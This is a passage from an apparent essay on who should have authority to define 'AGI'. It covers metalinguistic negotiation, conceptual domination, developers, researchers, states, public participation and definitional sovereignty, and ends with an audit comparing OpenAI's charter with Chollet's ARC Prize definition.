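People who argue about whether AGI has arrived are often, without noticing, arguing about how to use the term, because each side presents its claim as a fact about machines. In 2013 the philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell described this kind of argument as metalinguistic negotiation, in which speakers use a word in a certain way to promote that use. In their example, two people in a policy debate disagree about whether waterboarding is torture. One follows the United Nations definition, which covers severe suffering inflicted to punish a person or extract information. The other follows a standard the US Justice Department once used, which required pain as bad as that of organ failure or death. Each is right by their own definition, but Plunkett and Sundell think they still disagree about which definition people should use when deciding how to treat prisoners.

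The argument between Chen and Maudlin is similar. They could agree on everything a chatbot does and still disagree about whether behaviour should be enough for something to be called "intelligent".

### When one side isn't negotiating

Negotiation suggests that both sides are looking for the best answer. Shields (2021), in *Conceptual Domination*, thinks philosophers assume this too readily, and uses the torture case to show why. The narrow standard came from a 2002 Justice Department memo. Official policy banned torture, so a narrow definition let interrogators carry on. The legal scholar David Luban later told Congress that the memos looked as if their writers had decided to approve waterboarding and then worked backwards. The memos didn't mention a case in which a court upheld the convictions of law officers who had waterboarded prisoners, though any lawyer could have found it in seconds.

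Shields calls it conceptual domination when people use institutions to impose a view of a concept because it serves their interests, whether or not it is the best view. Suppose a scholar concludes after careful study that spending money is a form of speech, and a corporate lobbyist drafts a law that defines speech the same way. Only the scholar would give up this definition if someone produced a better argument.

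One conversation rarely shows what kind of person someone is, so Shields looks at how people behave over time. A manager, for example, may hold regular meetings to hear employees' ideas and then ignore all of them. Leaving people out isn't always domination. Cell biologists who meet to define cell death needn't invite amateurs, but they would be dominating if they excluded a qualified rival for not flattering the organisers. But when voters decide who may marry, every voter is entitled to a say.

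By this standard, a company that announces AGI under a loose definition isn't dominating anyone yet, because nobody has to adopt its usage. It would come much closer to domination if it lobbied for a law containing that definition and ignored every criticism. In later work, Shields advises conceptual engineers to check first whether people with institutional authority regularly try to impose the concept the engineers want to improve.

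### Developers

Developers see their systems before anyone else and can test them without the restrictions outsiders face. They can also act on a definition immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic already set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Aguilera Briones reports that OpenAI's leaders make the final decisions under its framework, with advice from an internal safety group, and that the company publishes its reasons for changing the framework. Anthropic also issues risk reports, keeps a public record of changes and says it aims to have independent reviewers.

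The main objection to letting developers decide what counts as AGI is that they have a stake in the answer. OpenAI wrote the best-known definition of AGI into its charter in 2018. In August 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", partly because people define it in different ways. Aguilera Briones points out that the company has kept raising money on the promise of building AGI. This isn't necessarily contradictory, since Altman could think the word is vague and still believe in the machines his investors are paying for. But if OpenAI loses interest in its own definition, it isn't clear who should judge whether it has done what its charter describes.

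### Researchers

Researchers know how to design tests and can publish criticisms of one another's tests. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which compares an AI with a well-educated adult, is a good example of this expertise. Its ten domains come from a theory of human abilities that psychologists developed before the debate about chatbots, so it was not designed to support a side in that debate.

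Expertise doesn't settle every question, though. A psychologist can show how well a machine remembers an address, but not whether a machine that forgets addresses deserves to be called generally intelligent. Researchers may also be less independent than they seem. Aguilera Briones found no financial or contractual interest in the verdict among Hendrycks and colleagues, but some of them are affiliated with AI laboratories or safety organisations. They also do the scoring with their own tests, and no outside body checks the scoring. Many other researchers can't take part on equal terms, because even the best universities have only a fraction of the computing power that large companies use.

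### States and standards bodies

Some kinds of work go badly unless everyone uses the same concepts. Doctors, insurers, lawyers and drug companies, for example, all rely on the World Health Organization's international classification of diseases. *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation* (Queloz and Bieber, 2021) treats this classification as a case where central control over concepts is justified. But a central definition can also do a lot of harm, as the classification did by listing homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1990.

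Queloz and Bieber think a liberal democracy has two reasons to keep it difficult to spread new concepts, though most conceptual engineers regard this difficulty as a problem to overcome. The first reason comes from the political theorist Judith Shklar, who held that memories of past cruelty should make us wary of concentrated power. Any institution that could easily improve people's concepts could just as easily corrupt them. Under the Nazis, newspapers, radio and schoolbooks increasingly used "heroism" only for military daring. The diarist Victor Klemperer noticed that young people still thought of heroism this way after the war, without realising it.

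Their other reason concerns consent. They imagine a Ministry of Conceptual Engineering that can get any concept into general use, with elected representatives approving each one. The ministry would still be dangerous, because it could influence what citizens mean by "legitimate". Citizens might then approve of the government because it had shaped the concept they were using to judge it.

This argument is strong against controlling concepts in every area of life, but much weaker against a regulator that defines AGI for its own licences. Queloz and Bieber accept that control comes in degrees, and suggest three checks on it: restricting it to one area, exercising it openly, and letting people remove those who misuse it.

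Standards bodies have narrower powers, but they can influence more than they intend. The Society of Automotive Engineers published its levels of driving automation to make communication clearer, and "Levels of AGI" copied the idea. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite critics who argue that the driving levels promote a single vision of transport's future, in which experts lead and automation is the aim. A scale of AGI levels could similarly make the highest level look like the goal everyone should pursue.

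### The people affected

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the public to help decide what future machine intelligence should be, and whether anyone should build it. They point out that people who promote AGI expect it to change nearly everyone's life, yet those most likely to suffer from AI have little say in defining AGI. They see this as a problem of epistemic justice, which concerns whose knowledge counts. When less powerful groups contribute little to a society's concepts, those concepts can fit their experience badly. For example, a poor understanding of sexual harassment harms women more than men.

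They also draw on Alexandrova and Fabian, who argue that researchers studying thick concepts such as health and well-being shouldn't rely on their own values when their work affects communities. The values should come from a political process that includes everyone with a stake in the research.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that it isn't enough for experts to publish the values behind their definitions. Their example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where rich countries supplied 89% of the government reviews of the summary for policymakers. Even if the panel disclosed every choice behind its emission figures, most people would need to understand carbon accounting before they could propose an alternative. Definitions of AGI probably have the same problem. Hendrycks and colleagues publish the weight of every item in theirs, but a nurse who thinks it neglects her kind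 of skill would have trouble turning that objection into a different test.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues regard expert knowledge as indispensable. They suggest combining it with public judgement through representative democracy and citizens' assemblies, rather than holding a referendum on every question. In 2017 Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, 99 ordinary people chaired by a judge, heard evidence on climate change and sent recommendations to parliament. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't say who would choose the members of an assembly on machine intelligence, what question it would answer, or whether anyone would have to follow its advice.

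Their reasons for wanting participation go beyond fairness. They follow the philosophers John Dewey and Elizabeth Anderson, who regard democracy as a kind of intelligence because a society that allows dissent can find out when its solutions don't work. Anderson's example is a study of community forestry groups in India and Nepal. Women were the main users of the forests, but many groups allowed only one member per household, usually a man, and met when women were busy at home. This made the groups less fair and also worse at managing the forests. The case also shows that a process can look participatory and still leave out the people who know most.

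The most serious objection is that a public may choose something nobody can test. An assembly might decide that general intelligence must include kindness, and judges would then have to measure it. To avoid this, citizens could decide which abilities matter and experts could build the tests. Experts could still drop an ability by calling it unmeasurable, but the assembly could at least ask them to explain why. It is also unclear which public should decide. An assembly in Ireland would have no authority over a company in California or its customers in Kenya.

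### Nobody

Perhaps no one should have authority over these words, because people disagree about what concepts are for, and even those who agree often can't predict which concept will work best. On this view, it is safer to let definitions compete. Definitions of "AGI" have done so since 2002, with researchers, companies and campaigners each proposing their own. This has produced some useful distinctions, such as the separate treatment of "weakly general" AI in forecasts.

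But competition doesn't give everyone an equal chance, because a large company can repeat its definition to millions of customers. Queloz and Bieber ask whether bad concepts might drive out good ones now that social media and automated accounts spread ideas. They also consider the objection that making concepts hard to change protects unjust ones already in use. They reply that the powerful usually benefit from such concepts and would probably take over any new power to change them. That is a good reason not to create an all-purpose ministry, but a weaker argument against a small panel that can only rule on whether a particular system meets a published definition.

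### Giving up AGI as the goal

Fewer people would need to settle what "AGI" means if AI research stopped treating it as the main aim. Blili-Hamelin and fifteen co-authors, including the other two authors of the 2024 paper, recommend this in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They describe six traps that make it hard to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse:

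- Illusion of consensus: people use the same word and assume they want the same thing.
- Supercharging bad science: a vague goal lets researchers count almost any result as progress, because nobody said beforehand what failure would look like.
- Presuming value-neutrality: researchers treat political or ethical choices as technical ones.
- Goal lottery: a goal wins because of money, prestige or luck. An example is competing for the top score on a benchmark that says little about real use.
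- Generality debt: developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.
- Normalised exclusion: the field gets used to setting goals without the communities and disciplines its work affects.

Instead, they want researchers to state specific goals, pursue many of them, and involve more people in choosing them. The history of AI gives some support to pursuing many goals. For decades most of the field neglected deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems, while companies invested heavily in expert systems, which follow hand-written rules. Researchers had trouble noticing this mistake because the field favoured a single approach.

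The co-authors reject the reply that AGI just needs a better definition, though they grant that "Levels of AGI" avoids the illusion of consensus and may reduce some of the other traps. They give three reasons. People usually want AGI as a goal because it gives the field one large, unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific ones. The words "general" and "intelligence" also carry hopes and fears that no careful definition will remove. And if the field does need an overall goal, they think it should be to support and benefit human beings.

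The first reason works only against putting AGI ahead of all other goals. A laboratory could pursue it alongside better weather forecasts and hearing aids without falling into a trap. The problem with the third is that people disagree about what benefits human beings at least as much as they disagree about AGI. The co-authors expect democratic procedures to deal with that disagreement, which brings back the question of who decides. The second reason is the strongest, because people tend to keep a word's associations after learning a new definition.

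Another reply draws on the computer scientist Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that general methods that make use of more computing tend to beat methods that build in human ways of thinking. If he is right, aiming for generality may be the quickest way to reach many specific goals, including medical ones. But this is an argument for general methods, which people can use without mentioning AGI.

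The claim that talk of AGI makes the traps worse is hard to assess because most of the paper's examples, such as chasing benchmark scores, are problems throughout AI research. A better test would be to compare papers that invoke AGI with similar ones that don't and see which group states its hypotheses more clearly.

### Definitions from abroad

Most governments can't avoid the word by changing their research goals, because they buy and regulate systems that other people have built and described. Aguilera Briones calls these governments definition-takers. A country can store its data at home and build its own computing centres, and still judge AI by a foreign laboratory's categories.

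Aguilera Briones proposes definitional sovereignty as a remedy. This is a public's capacity to contest a definition it didn't write, certify whether a system meets it, and revise it under rules its own institutions are accountable for. A government can adopt a foreign definition and keep this sovereignty if it can examine the definition, help to change it, check how it applies locally, and abandon it when it conflicts with the public interest.

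Aguilera Briones describes several positions between writing a definition and accepting one. A "contesting taker" adopts a definition but has enough experts to document where it fails and to refuse particular revisions. A "co-author" joins the bodies that write standards. Both cost far less than competing with the large laboratories, which matters in Latin America, where the nineteen countries in one regional index produce about 6.6% of the world's economic output but receive about 1.12% of global investment in AI.

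Handing the definition to a national ministry wouldn't be enough, because a domestic group can capture it as easily as an outsider can. Companies, workers, researchers and security services all want the line in different places. A ministry of industry that has subsidised a national AI company, and wants it to be the first in the region to announce AGI, has the same reason as a foreign laboratory to set a low threshold. Aguilera Briones therefore also requires that the public can challenge the definition, that several groups have a voice, that officials publish their reasons, and that courts or other bodies can review the result. These conditions are close to Queloz and Bieber's checks, although Aguilera Briones is responding to too little control over a definition, and Queloz and Bieber to too much.

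Aguilera Briones accepts that shared definitions are a public good, because they let countries compare results and spare small states the cost of writing standards. The objection is only to adopting them without being able to question them. Two countries could have identical definitions in their rules while only one was able to reject the next version.

However, being able to reject a revision may be less useful than it sounds, because a country's companies may have to follow the new version anyway if all its trading partners accept it. Aguilera Briones also acknowledges that no state or standards body has tried the framework, so we don't know whether it would improve decisions.

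### Auditing two definitions

Aguilera Briones asks five questions about who controls a definition, separately from the scores for how well judges could apply it. The table gives the answers for OpenAI's charter and for Chollet's definition as ARC Prize, a non-profit, tests it.

| | OpenAI's charter | Chollet's definition and ARC Prize's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it? | A developer | Chollet, with the foundation running the tests |
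| What does the author stand to gain? | Money and contractual advantages, possibly from either verdict | Wider use of the tests and the prize, which it discloses |
| Who certifies success? | Nobody in particular | A public competition with set rules |
| Is there an outside check or appeal? | No | Partly: anyone can enter, but the foundation designs the tasks |
| Who may revise it? | OpenAI, by no published procedure | The foundation, which numbers each version and explains it in public |

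OpenAI can gain from either verdict because announcing AGI may attract investors, while denying it may avoid regulation or contractual obligations. We therefore can't predict which way the company will lean just from knowing that it has an interest. Its freedom under the charter to choose when to raise the question may matter more.

ARC Prize does better on every question, but it isn't neutral. Aguilera Briones lists its interest in the success of its tests, but doesn't mention that ARC Prize's founders, Chollet and Mike Knoop, started a company in January 2025 to work towards AGI. Because the foundation exists to measure the remaining gap between humans and machines, it also has some reason to keep finding one. Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer create tests that are easy for humans and impossible for AI, and the people who create the tests are best placed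 to say when that has happened.

The 2026 disagreement about harnesses is a useful check on the table. ARC Prize published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores, so readers could judge for themselves, but it chose which score to use for comparing models, and OpenAI had no independent body to appeal to. Neither definition gives the public a role in certifying or revising it.

### Does it matter who wrote it?

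Aguilera Briones argues that an author's stake in a definition doesn't make the definition false but does affect whether it is fit to be a public standard. We are right to be suspicious of a safety rule written by the company it regulates, even if the rule is technically sound.

Shields's scholar and lobbyist define speech in exactly the same words, so neither definition can be better than the other. If a definition leaves nothing open, we can judge it by what it does and ignore where it came from. Suspicion of the source still helps us decide where to look for faults. Luban had reason to distrust the torture memos, but the fault he found, the missing case, was in the memos themselves.

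Most definitions of AGI leave room for interpretation. Suppose a system outperforms people at jobs that account for 55% of all wages. A company that wanted to announce AGI could say that the system met the definition in OpenAI's charter, since 55% is most of the economically valuable work. A company that wanted to wait could say, under the same definition, that "work" includes running a home, or that the system still needs too much supervision to count as "highly autonomous". If whoever wrote a definition also interprets it, their interests affect every verdict, and the standard works less well in practice even though its wording hasn't changed. A precise definition reduces this problem, and so does having someone else interpret a vague one.

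Trust also matters in its own right when a definition has to settle a dispute. The losing side has to accept the result, and it may refuse if the winner wrote the test, however good the test is. Queloz (2022), in *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem*, raises a more general version of this problem. Conceptual engineers have to show people why they should accept a new concept's authority. The concept's precision is a good enough reason only where people already care about precision. In other cases, he thinks, engineers should look at what the concept does for its users.

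The same test applies to Aguilera Briones, who discloses that wider interest in definitional sovereignty would help the author's career. That is a reason to read the arguments carefully, but it doesn't weaken them, because readers can check the reasoning. Readers can't check in advance how an interested party will interpret a vague definition. A forecaster could safely use OpenAI's definition without trusting OpenAI if someone else decided when the forecast had come true.
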